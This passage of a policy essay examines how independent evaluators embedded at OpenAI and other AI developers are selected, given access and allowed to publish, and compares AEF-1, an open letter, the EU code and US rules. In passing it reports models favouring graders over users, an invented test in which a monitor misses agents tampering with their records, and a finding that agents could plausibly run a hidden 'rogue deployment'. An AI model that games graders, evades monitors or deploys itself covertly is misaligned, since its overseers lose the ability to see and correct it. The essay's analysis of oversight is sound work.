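Each Transluce employee needs OpenAI's approval before the pilot starts, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are sensible grounds, but a manager who dislikes a critic could call her a confidentiality risk, which would be hard to disprove. The World Bank's managers have no such power over the evaluators who judge them. Transluce could guard against misuse by stating in its report how many people OpenAI turned down and on which grounds.

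OpenAI's protocols for the pilots also provide for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which make people wait before moving from one role to another. If an assessor has to wait a year before taking a job at OpenAI, she has less reason to please the company. A wait before assessing or joining a competitor protects OpenAI's secrets but does little for readers of her report. METR, which also has staff inside Anthropic, might need both kinds of waiting period.

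Apollo has a conflict of interest that a waiting period would not remove. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes tests for scheming that the company developed with Apollo, along with stress tests of an early method of reducing it. If OpenAI used that method on the models in the pilot, Apollo would partly be judging its own research, and the UN Evaluation Group would probably want different people to do it. The joint work has not been especially flattering to OpenAI, though. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it showed that as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour satisfying a grader over doing what the user asked.

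### Conversations with employees

Apollo may talk to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else at the company approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

That works well when the assessors know whom they need to talk to, but badly when an employee has noticed something the assessors have never heard of. Most employees in that position would probably say nothing, because they would have to tell OpenAI that they wanted to talk, a few weeks after it dismissed three safety researchers over its rules on sensitive information.

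Apollo also can't automatically publish what an approved employee tells it. It can use the information only if OpenAI formally confirms it, which the company calls attestation, or if Apollo establishes the same fact independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Suppose that Tern, the invented tester, is working inside Halden, and an engineer mentions over lunch that one of Halden's monitors was switched off for most of October. Tern could ask Halden to attest to this. Halden might confirm it, or correct it if the engineer had misremembered or confused two monitors. Tern could also look for the gap in the monitor's records, and would then need no attestation. If Halden refused to attest and Tern could not access the records, Tern could report only that Halden had declined to attest to a statement about its monitoring, and that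 Tern therefore could not say whether the monitoring was complete.

The rule makes sense because evaluators try not to rest a serious finding on one person's remark, and a false attestation by a company is more serious than an engineer's faulty memory. But Halden can infer from the request that somebody talked, and if only five approved employees knew about the monitor, it can guess who. Tern would protect the engineer better by looking for the records first and by including the question in a long list of routine ones. Halden could help by agreeing not to ask what prompted any request for attestation.

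### A conclusion without its evidence

Apollo and Transluce write their own reports, and OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential material. Apollo has secured an extra condition. According to its announcement, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may ask for the removal of evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. This condition is useful, but nearly everything an assessor sees inside OpenAI is confidential, so the company will usually have another reason to ask for a removal.

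The teams can also tell the public about the restrictions. OpenAI's published contract excerpts from 2025 made even the terms of an agreement confidential. Transluce can now report what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or refused, and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights and considers them essential to its pilot.

To see what these rights can repair, suppose that Tern tests whether Halden's monitor would catch an agent tampering with its own records. Tern plants 200 attempts in a copy of Halden's system. The results are invented:

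| Kind of task | Planted attempts | Missed by the monitor | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 150 | 6 | 4% |
| Long | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| All | 200 | 36 | 18% |

Tern concludes that the monitor is not reliable enough for agents on long tasks. Halden accepts the conclusion but removes the table, the examples and the description of how Tern hid the attempts, saying they would teach people to evade the monitor. The published report therefore states the conclusion without any of the supporting evidence.

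Readers now know that Halden has a problem, which is the most important finding in the report. They can't tell whether the monitor missed 60% of the attempts or 15%, whether Tern planted fifty attempts or five, or whether the attempts resembled what a real agent would do. If Halden announces next year that it has improved the monitor, readers will have no earlier figure to compare with the new results.

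If Tern noted that Halden had removed the evidence, readers would not blame Tern for vagueness and would know how much they were taking on trust. Transluce says it can disclose whether OpenAI's restrictions "meaningfully impacted" its conclusions. Under that wording, a strict lawyer could argue that Tern had nothing to disclose, because removing the evidence left its conclusion unchanged. Apollo is also allowed to explain how redactions affect readers' ability to assess its conclusions, which covers this example. Transluce would do well to ask for the same wording.

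No such note can replace the missing table. Without the evidence, readers can only rely on their opinion of the evaluator, so redactions make her independence matter more. Halden could restore much of what was lost by letting Tern publish the 60% figure without the method, because the figure alone would not help anyone evade the monitor.

A developer may also redact unevenly. Halden wants readers to believe its good results, so it has more reason to leave in evidence for those than evidence for a failure. Tern could expose this pattern by publishing separate counts of the cuts that affected favourable and unfavourable findings.

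Reports of refused requests work a little differently, because a refusal is itself weak evidence that the records are embarrassing. Suppose Halden refuses 10% of requests for harmless records and 40% of requests for embarrassing ones. If a reader starts with a 10% suspicion that certain records are embarrassing, a refusal should raise it to about 31%, so an innocent explanation is still more likely. The right to report refusals probably helps mostly by deterring them, since a company that expects its refusals to be published will make fewer. It doesn't help with records that the evaluators never knew to ask for.

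Assessors may also have to delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of the seven principles OpenAI published for outside assessors in September was time to fix findings before publication. Security researchers commonly give companies this time. The delay makes sense for a working attack on a safeguard, but less sense for a finding that some past training encouraged deception, because no attacker could use that finding.

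### Unreleased models and the Safety and Security Committee

Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish results about such models. This looks like the most damaging restriction in its terms. An internal research model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face investigation, so under the same restriction METR could have told the public about hardly any of them.

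OpenAI can reasonably want to keep an unreleased model secret, since a competitor might learn something about how OpenAI built it even from the model's weaknesses. But such secrets lose value quickly, so OpenAI could let Transluce publish after the model's release or, if OpenAI never releases it, after a fixed period such as six months.

The Safety and Security Committee, which Transluce describes as an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, will receive the full report without redactions, presumably including whatever Transluce learns about internal models. If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce first raises the matter with its contact at the company, then with executives and the committee. If that fails, it can take its concerns to the committee directly.

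This is better than anything in the published terms for tests before release, under which a report could go no further than the manager whose work it criticised. It resembles the World Bank's practice of sending evaluations to its Board, but the committee has a much smaller role. The committee does not appoint Transluce or control its access, and Transluce's terms don't require the committee to answer the report. The committee could decide to do nothing about a worrying finding on an internal model, and the public might never know it had faced that decision. OpenAI could fix part of this by having the committee publish a short response to each report, saying how many recommendations it accepted and how many concerned matters it could not discuss.

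### Is Goodfire evaluating or consulting?

Goodfire's researchers will use their company's platform to monitor and debug training runs and to work on alignment. OpenAI says the findings are mainly for its own researchers, who will use them to make models safer. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns.

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, is glad that OpenAI is getting the help but thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Programme evaluators would mostly agree with him, because an evaluator's job is to judge how good something is. A consultant who finds the fault in a training run and helps to repair it may also make a judgement, but the client is paying for the repair.

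Some of the work could still count as formative evaluation, since it may help OpenAI improve a model still in training. Suppose Goodfire reports that a training method is making a model more deceptive, and OpenAI's researchers then change the method. Patton would approve, because the people who needed the finding asked for it and acted on it. Scriven would object only if someone later cited Goodfire's presence as proof that an independent party had found the model safe. By then Goodfire would have helped build the model, and under the UN group's rule the same people could not judge it.

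The problem is mainly the label. OpenAI calls all four teams embedded assessors, which suggests that four independent organisations are assessing the company when only three are. Calling Goodfire a technical adviser would not harm OpenAI or diminish the work.

Goodfire's commercial position is another reason for the distinction. According to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. The refusal suggests that its founders care about staying separate. But OpenAI may want to buy Goodfire in the future, and the price would depend partly on how useful OpenAI's researchers find it. That prospect gives a consultant an ordinary incentive to do good work, but it would give an evaluator a larger conflict of interest than any fee would.

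### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow. She said that only two of the teams seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack. She thinks employees matter because they show outsiders what they have missed. Slack could help in the same way. An assessor who reads there that engineers spent a week arguing about a strange result will know to ask about it, even if no formal document mentions it.

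OpenAI has reasons to keep Slack closed to assessors. The messages would include much about products, colleagues' private lives and research unrelated to safety, and two of the four teams have ties to Anthropic through donations from its staff or investment from the company. OpenAI could still let assessors search the channels about the training run or tests they are examining.

Tomek Korbak, one of the dismissed researchers, objected to the whole design. He wrote that embedded auditing works only if the auditors have an employee's access, rather than a specific job to do. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to abandon quietly. Korbak is in open dispute with the company, so he is not a neutral judge of its motives. But he was also METR's contact during the Hugging Face investigation, which improved greatly once OpenAI gave more access than it had planned.

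Mowshowitz is more pleased than either of them. He thinks OpenAI chose credible partners for valuable work that nobody forced it to commission, but that the pilots clearly fall short of what Altman promised. OpenAI presented them as meeting its commitments under a separate agreement, the White House Accord, and didn't mention Altman's promise. Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that the company may be retreating from that promise. He hopes the pilots will lead to its fulfillment.

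OpenAI replied to NPR that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, and that it expects the relationships to deepen and to help establish good practice. Starting small is reasonable when four organisations are arriving at once, since a leak in the first month could end the experiment for everyone. The point about standards is weaker, because Transluce already plans to document its conditions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's rules, and nobody needs an industry standard to see whether a company has kept its own promise. OpenAI could answer most of the criticism by publishing dates for each extension of access.

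### Apollo's dispute with OpenAI

The question of whether access would deepen had already come up by early December, when Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI was treating the full scope of Apollo's assessment as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access" that OpenAI had intended to give. Chen also said the company was disappointed at an attempt to influence its decisions while talks were continuing.

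Apollo had already said that the pilot's terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Nightingale then wrote in a memo that OpenAI was now offering less access than it had announced in November, and too little for Apollo to assess the claims it was there to check.

Both sides may be describing the same offer. OpenAI announced that Apollo would receive "selected" models and training data for its first stage, which could mean only a small set. Chen's word "initial" also suggests that more could follow. But the pilot lasts only four months, so each month spent negotiating takes up a quarter of it.

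Nightingale is right about the claims, even if everyone acted in good faith. "Training did not encourage subversion" is a claim about all of the training, so Apollo could refute it by finding one bad part but would need to examine many parts to support it well. Suppose that a model's training has ten parts, and a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that one of them encourages subversion. Tern examines one part, picked at random, and finds nothing wrong. Even if Tern never makes mistakes, the reader should lower her estimate only to about 47%. If Halden picked the part, the reader should hardly change her estimate. Tern also could not learn from any amount of training data whether models had attempted subversion later, while working inside the company.

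Meinke's complaint is some of the best evidence so far that an embedded evaluator will speak up against its host. He made it near the start of the pilot, when Apollo still had most of its access to gain or lose. It irritated Chen, understandably, since few companies enjoy negotiating in public. But if assessors are allowed to describe their limits only after negotiations end, the public will learn that the scope is narrow too late for it to be widened.

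OpenAI has more at stake than the pilot itself. Faisal writes that the company has resisted publicly led oversight, arguing that the US government lacks the expertise to evaluate frontier models and that the industry can keep itself safe by hosting organisations such as Apollo. OpenAI would find that argument much harder to make if Apollo reported that it could not assess the claims.

### The eight questions

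| Question | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the evaluator? | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff | OpenAI |
| Who pays? | Apollo generally charges a fee; OpenAI provides computing | METR's donors | Transluce's donors; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | A commercial company; OpenAI's policy is to offer assessors payment |
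| Who sets the questions? | Four agreed claims, with their scope in dispute | METR, within one training run | An agreed subject, OpenAI's own alignment tests | Mainly the needs of OpenAI's researchers |
| What access and time does the evaluator get? | Six people for four months, with selected models and records and pre-approved employees | Saved versions, transcripts and monitoring records from one run | Six weeks with a handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | Models' internal computations during training |
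| Who controls publication? | Apollo, subject to redactions, which OpenAI may not request merely because a finding is unfavourable | METR, after OpenAI removes confidential information | Transluce, subject to redactions and a bar on results about internal-only models | Goodfire, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
| Who receives the findings and must respond? | OpenAI and the public | OpenAI and the public | The Safety and Security Committee in full, then the public; no stated duty to respond | OpenAI's researchers first |
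| What other ties exist? | Joint research with OpenAI, and monitoring software for sale | Staff inside Anthropic, and a Hugging Face investigator married to a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board | Donations from employees of Anthropic and OpenAI | Anthropic's investment, and OpenAI's reported interest in buying the company |
| What protects the evaluator after an unwelcome finding? | The right to explain its limits publicly | Donors' commitments and its work at Anthropic | Its donors, and a direct route to the committee | Other customers |

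No single team has all the best terms. Apollo can explain how redactions affect readers' ability to judge its work, Transluce can send its full findings to the committee, and METR can set its own priorities within the training run. Since Apollo and Transluce may describe their conditions publicly, each team can see much of what the others obtained and ask for it in the next round. OpenAI would find it awkward to tell one team that it can't grant a right it has already given another.

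## Standards and laws for independent model testing

Each of OpenAI's four teams negotiated its own terms. With a common standard, a tester could ask a developer to accept a known list of conditions instead of bargaining for each one, and readers could see which conditions the developer had refused. Testing organisations have written such a standard. Some governments now call for outside testing, but they say much less about what makes an evaluator independent.

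### What AEF-1 asks for

The AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, in 2025. It sets out what an evaluator needs before calling a test independent.

Bak-Coleman quotes section 2.2, which requires that the developer has not exercised "organizational or financial control over the evaluator". The clause allows the developer to pay the evaluator. SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, asks some companies to cover the cost of its tests and takes no money for other tests, but never lets funding depend on the results. Control is harder to recognise than payment. If the invented tester Tern earned half its income from Halden, Halden could influence Tern without giving it an order. Bak-Coleman adds that the clause covers only the developer whose model is being tested, so a rival developer could control the evaluator without breaching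 the clause.

Section 2.4 requires evaluators to clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest. More specific questions follow, such as whether a competitor owns part of the evaluator and whether anyone on the team also works for the developer or a direct competitor. Evaluators can keep a conflict as long as they disclose it.

Charnock and colleagues quote a requirement for "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated", and point out that AEF-1 does not specify when each kind of access is necessary. Some vagueness is sensible, because a tester needs less access to find out whether a model refuses dangerous requests than to find out whether it is underperforming on purpose. But a developer and a tester can easily disagree about what is sufficient, and the developer controls the access.

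SecureBio's account of how it follows the standard describes the remaining requirements. The evaluator chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and the text of its public report. It reports which tests it ran, with which tools and settings, on which versions of the model and for how long. It can withhold hazardous information and trade secrets, but it must say whether leaving them out materially affects its conclusions.

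Evaluators declare their own compliance by answering a checklist at the end of the standard, so readers have to do most of the checking. The forum itself has called for stronger enforcement of conditions like these.

### How METR and SecureBio applied it

METR included an AEF-1 checklist in its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information, such as how they used those models themselves. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) helped METR negotiate the agreements. Meyers writes in *A CEO Perspective on METR’s Frontier AI Risk Findings* that none of the four companies had the right to approve the conclusions.

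METR used that freedom to conclude that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people knowing. Assessing four companies together probably made this unflattering conclusion easier to publish, since a company that withdrew in protest would have drawn attention to itself.

But AEF-1 can't make an evaluator use its editorial control boldly. METR admitted that it left weak but unflattering claims out of this report, and it could do that and still meet the standard's requirement that the evaluator control the text.

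Bak-Coleman's complaint about the employment check also applies to this report. One contributor had recently left OpenAI, one of the companies the report assessed. The checklist does not show this because it covers only simultaneous employment, so METR did not answer it wrongly. Medical and scientific journals usually ask about earlier ties too, and the journal PNAS counts any competing interest from the previous 48 months.

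For its November assessment of Anthropic, METR again answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment, although one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic. Bak-Coleman cites the disclosure section of METR's assessment for these talks, so METR seems to have told readers about them even though no question on the checklist required it. The general duty in section 2.4 is meant for such disclosures. Bak-Coleman is right that the questions are too narrow, but the clause above them is broader than his examples suggest. The forum could fix most of this problem by asking about jobs and consulting in the past four years and about any current talks. METR and its peers would then have to list many former employees of developers, but would not have to exclude anyone.

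SecureBio goes beyond AEF-1 in ways that would have prevented much of the trouble over FrontierMath. It keeps some tasks entirely to itself and compares models' scores on those with their scores on shared tasks. It withholds the solutions to its private tests from companies and reports only overall scores, so that a developer can't work out which tasks to improve on. It also plants identifying strings in its tests to help it detect leaks. Developers may not train on any of the material.

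Under SecureBio's rule on redactions, developers have "no authority to redact our results to conceal performance or unfavorable findings". A developer can still identify confidential business information for removal before publication, and SecureBio has to decide whether confidentiality is the real reason.

Neither SecureBio nor AEF-1 can make a developer wait. SecureBio's time with GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, fell short of what AEF-1 suggests for much of this work. SecureBio's policy is to say publicly if it thinks its access was inadequate. This is honest, but it leaves readers to decide how much a test is worth when the tester says its access was inadequate.

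METR's staff also contributed to AEF-1, according to its *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025), so both adopters were following rules they had helped to write. Adoption by a commercial firm such as Accenture would be a harder test of the standard, because the firm's checklist would have to disclose that it has a joint business group with the developer it was judging.

### The open letter of September 2026

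On 18 September 2026, the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, the AI Evaluator Forum published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. More than 100 people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. It sets five conditions for evaluators who work inside a developer:

- **Independence.** Evaluators keep full editorial control, and disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest. No frontier developer owns or governs them, does other significant business with them, or makes any reward depend on their findings.
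- **Several viewpoints.** Each developer embeds more than one organisation and lets them report where they disagree with one another or with its employees.
- **Transparency.** Evaluators can describe their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak to the developer's board promptly and without a filter. The developer can redact evidence only through a time-limited process, to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
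- **Protection from retaliation.** Evaluators who reach unflattering conclusions by reasonable methods have some protection from lawsuits, and can be confident that their funding will continue.
- **Access.** Evaluators see what senior employees doing similar risk assessments see, except for sensitive data belonging to customers and other outsiders. They can also talk candidly to relevant staff one to one.

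The time limit applies only to the process of redacting. Halden could not hold up Tern's report for six months while its lawyers read it, but the passages they removed could stay secret forever. The permitted grounds for redaction are also fairly wide. Anthropic could probably defend most of its cuts to METR's November assessment as protecting critical intellectual property.

The clause on retaliation protects evaluators but not employees who talk to them, such as Korbak, METR's former contact at OpenAI. A developer could comply with the clause and still make its staff afraid to have the candid conversations that the condition on access calls for.

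Some of the signatories have an interest in the ban on other significant business. They work for organisations that do this kind of testing, including Transluce, METR, SecureBio and FAR.AI, and the ban would exclude large consulting firms that might compete with them. It is still a good rule, and close to what American accountants already accept.

The two texts are stricter than the evaluation codes on some points and much weaker on others.

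| | AEF-1 | Open letter | Evaluation codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other business with the client | General duty to disclose conflicts | No significant other business | AEA: disclose and manage |
| Past and future jobs | Specific question only about simultaneous jobs | General duty to disclose and mitigate conflicts | UN group excludes people with past or expected responsibility for the subject; development banks also exclude people seeking a job |
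| Redaction | Evaluator indicates whether it affected the conclusions | Limited time and grounds | UN group: conditions agreed in advance; development banks: managers cannot restrict content |
| Selection of the evaluator | Developer may choose | Developer may choose | UN group: open competition; development banks: the board appoints the head |
| Response to findings | Adopters publish reports; SecureBio's account mentions no duty on developers | Direct line to the board, but no required response | UN group: formal management response |
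| Protection | Bak-Coleman argues that it cannot address the threat of lost access | Covers outside organisations, including their funding | Development banks: covers their own evaluation staff |

The letter's protection for outside organisations improves on the development banks' rule, but its weakness is that the developer has to provide most of it. A promise that Tern will remain funded after a harsh report means little unless the money comes from a source Halden can't control.

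A formal response, like the one the UN group requires, would be an easy addition to both texts.

### The European code

The European Union comes closest to requiring outside evaluation. Its AI Act requires companies to evaluate general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", but lets them do this internally. The code of practice, completed in July 2025, calls for outside evaluators. Companies can follow the code to show that they comply with the Act, but signing it is voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed in 2025, while Meta declined.

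Signatories agree to have qualified independent outsiders evaluate a model for each systemic risk, with two exceptions. They don't need an outsider if the new model is at least as safe, for that risk, as a model that has already been fully assessed. They can also do without one if they searched early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 working days, and found nobody qualified. In that case, they must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

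Both exceptions are reasonable, but a developer could abuse either. The developer itself judges whether a new model is as safe as an old one, and it may be wrong for reasons an outside tester would have discovered. The developer could also be partly responsible for failing to find a tester. If Halden offers ten days and a strict confidentiality agreement, and Tern declines because it could not do the job properly, Halden may be able to say that it looked and found nobody. Regulators could guard against this by asking to see the terms Halden offered.

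The code also calls for "appropriate" access, which it describes as best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues suggest that best practice could mean black-box access with minimal information, which might be enough for a minor update. The state of the art would mean grey-box access with substantial information, for a model significantly more capable than the last. Something more innovative would mean white-box access with comprehensive information, for the largest jumps in capability or for cases where the decision to release depends on the result. These are proposals, and a developer could argue that black-box access is appropriate in every case.

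For testing after release, signatories to the code should give independent evaluators free access and not retaliate against those who respect certain limits. This protects an evaluator from a lawsuit or a blocked account, but not from being left out of early testing of the next model.

Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that breaks the code has not automatically broken the law. It can try to show compliance in another way, but it would then have to persuade a regulator that its own tests were good enough. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop its AI Office held on who should count as a qualified and independent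 evaluator.

### The White House Accord and state law

In the United States, the broadest commitment is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control. They should monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, and have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work. An independent board committee should receive the reports and ensure that the company fixes the problems.

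The accord is better than AEF-1 or the open letter on one point, because it gives a named body, the committee, the job of acting on an evaluator's findings. This is close to the World Bank's arrangement. But the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the accord's terms similarly.

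The accord gave OpenAI a less demanding promise than Altman's to cite for its four pilots. The accord is only two pages long, and one page is for signatures, which leaves little room to define "independent". Anthropic could reasonably present Accenture as meeting the requirement for an external evaluator, despite their joint business.

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, is binding but requires less. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report how involved outside evaluators were in those assessments. The law doesn't require them to hire outside evaluators, and legislators dropped a provision for independent audits before passing it. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, was due to take effect in January 2027.

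SB 53 has a good rule on redactions. A developer that removes material from a document the law requires must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing what the redaction protects. It must also keep the full version for five years. The rule covers only the developer's documents, but a legislature could extend it to evaluators' reports with a short amendment.

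The law also protects some employees who report serious dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company. Outside evaluators are not among the listed recipients, so the law would do little to help an employee in Korbak's position.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) covers proposals in state and federal bills, executive actions and industry plans. According to LAist's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, though lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

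### Would a mandate make testing more honest?

The main pitfall is that a company that must have an audit may look for an easy one. Suppose that a law requires Halden to hire an outside tester of its choice before each release, and that a serious finding would delay the release at a cost of $50 million. Tern charges $400,000 and has a 20% chance of making such a finding. A more lenient firm charges $1 million and has a 2% chance. With these invented figures, Halden's expected costs are:

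- with Tern, $0.4 million + 0.20 × $50 million, or $10.4 million
- with the lenient firm, $1 million + 0.02 × $50 million, or $2 million

Halden would save $8.4 million by choosing a worse test, even though the test itself would cost more than twice as much. This resembles the situation in Gujarat before the experiment, except that the lenient auditors there also charged low fees.

Without the law, Halden would have less use for the lenient firm. It might still hire a tester to find faults it had missed or to reassure sceptical customers, but a tester known for leniency does neither well. Voluntary testing therefore tends to attract developers who want a credible result, but those who would rather not be tested can decline, and any developer can stop once it no longer finds testing useful.

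Supporters of voluntary standards can cite programme evaluation, where codes with almost no enforcement changed ordinary practice. The codes spread largely through organisations, such as AmeriCorps, that commission or fund evaluations but are not themselves being evaluated. Frontier AI has fewer such clients, but an insurer or a government department buying AI could fill this role by refusing to rely on any test without a published AEF-1 checklist.

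The prospect of regulation seems to change what developers do, though not always by much, since they can improve a written policy much faster than they can give up control over who tests their models. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that five leading developers published and updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but that the frameworks sometimes lacked "genuinely independent audits".

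The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. This could happen if a law adopted AEF-1 unchanged. Its question about simultaneous employment is a useful prompt when evaluators answer it voluntarily, but in a statute it could give companies a defence. An evaluator with a job offer from Halden could answer "No", and Halden could then claim that its tester met the legal definition of independence.

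Testing mandates would be safer if developers did not choose their testers. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to provide accreditation and funding, because safety claims now rely on companies' own tests or on assessors they select. If that body also assigned the work, Halden could no longer choose a lenient tester. Someone would still have to recheck a sample of the tests, as was done in Gujarat.

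On balance, a legal mandate for testing seems worth having, but only if someone other than the developer chooses the tester. A mandate that leaves this choice to developers could easily make matters worse, because their fees would fund the growth of firms that compete on leniency while careful testers remain small.

### The eight questions

Suppose that Tern tests Halden's next model and follows AEF-1 completely, in the way SecureBio interprets it.

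| Question | An evaluator working fully under AEF-1 |
|---|---|
| Who selects the evaluator? | Halden |
| Who pays? | Halden or donors; Tern discloses the funding, which cannot depend on the results or give Halden control |
| Who sets the questions? | Tern chooses the methods, though Halden can still decide what to invite it to test |
| What access and time does the evaluator get? | Enough to assess the characteristics under test, with 20 working days suggested for much of the work; Tern reports any shortfall |
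| Who controls publication? | Tern writes the report; Halden can identify confidential information but cannot remove a finding because it is unfavourable |
| Who receives the findings and must respond? | Halden and the public; Halden has no stated duty to respond |
| What other ties exist? | Tern discloses them, but the checklist has no specific question about recent jobs or pending offers |
| What protects the evaluator after an unwelcome finding? | Its right to publish; Halden can still decline to invite it back |

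AEF-1 works best on matters Tern controls, such as its methods, disclosures and the wording of its report. However carefully Tern completes the checklist, it can't appoint itself, make Halden answer or guarantee that it will be invited back. Changing that would require Halden to give up some of its power over these things, or a law to take it away.
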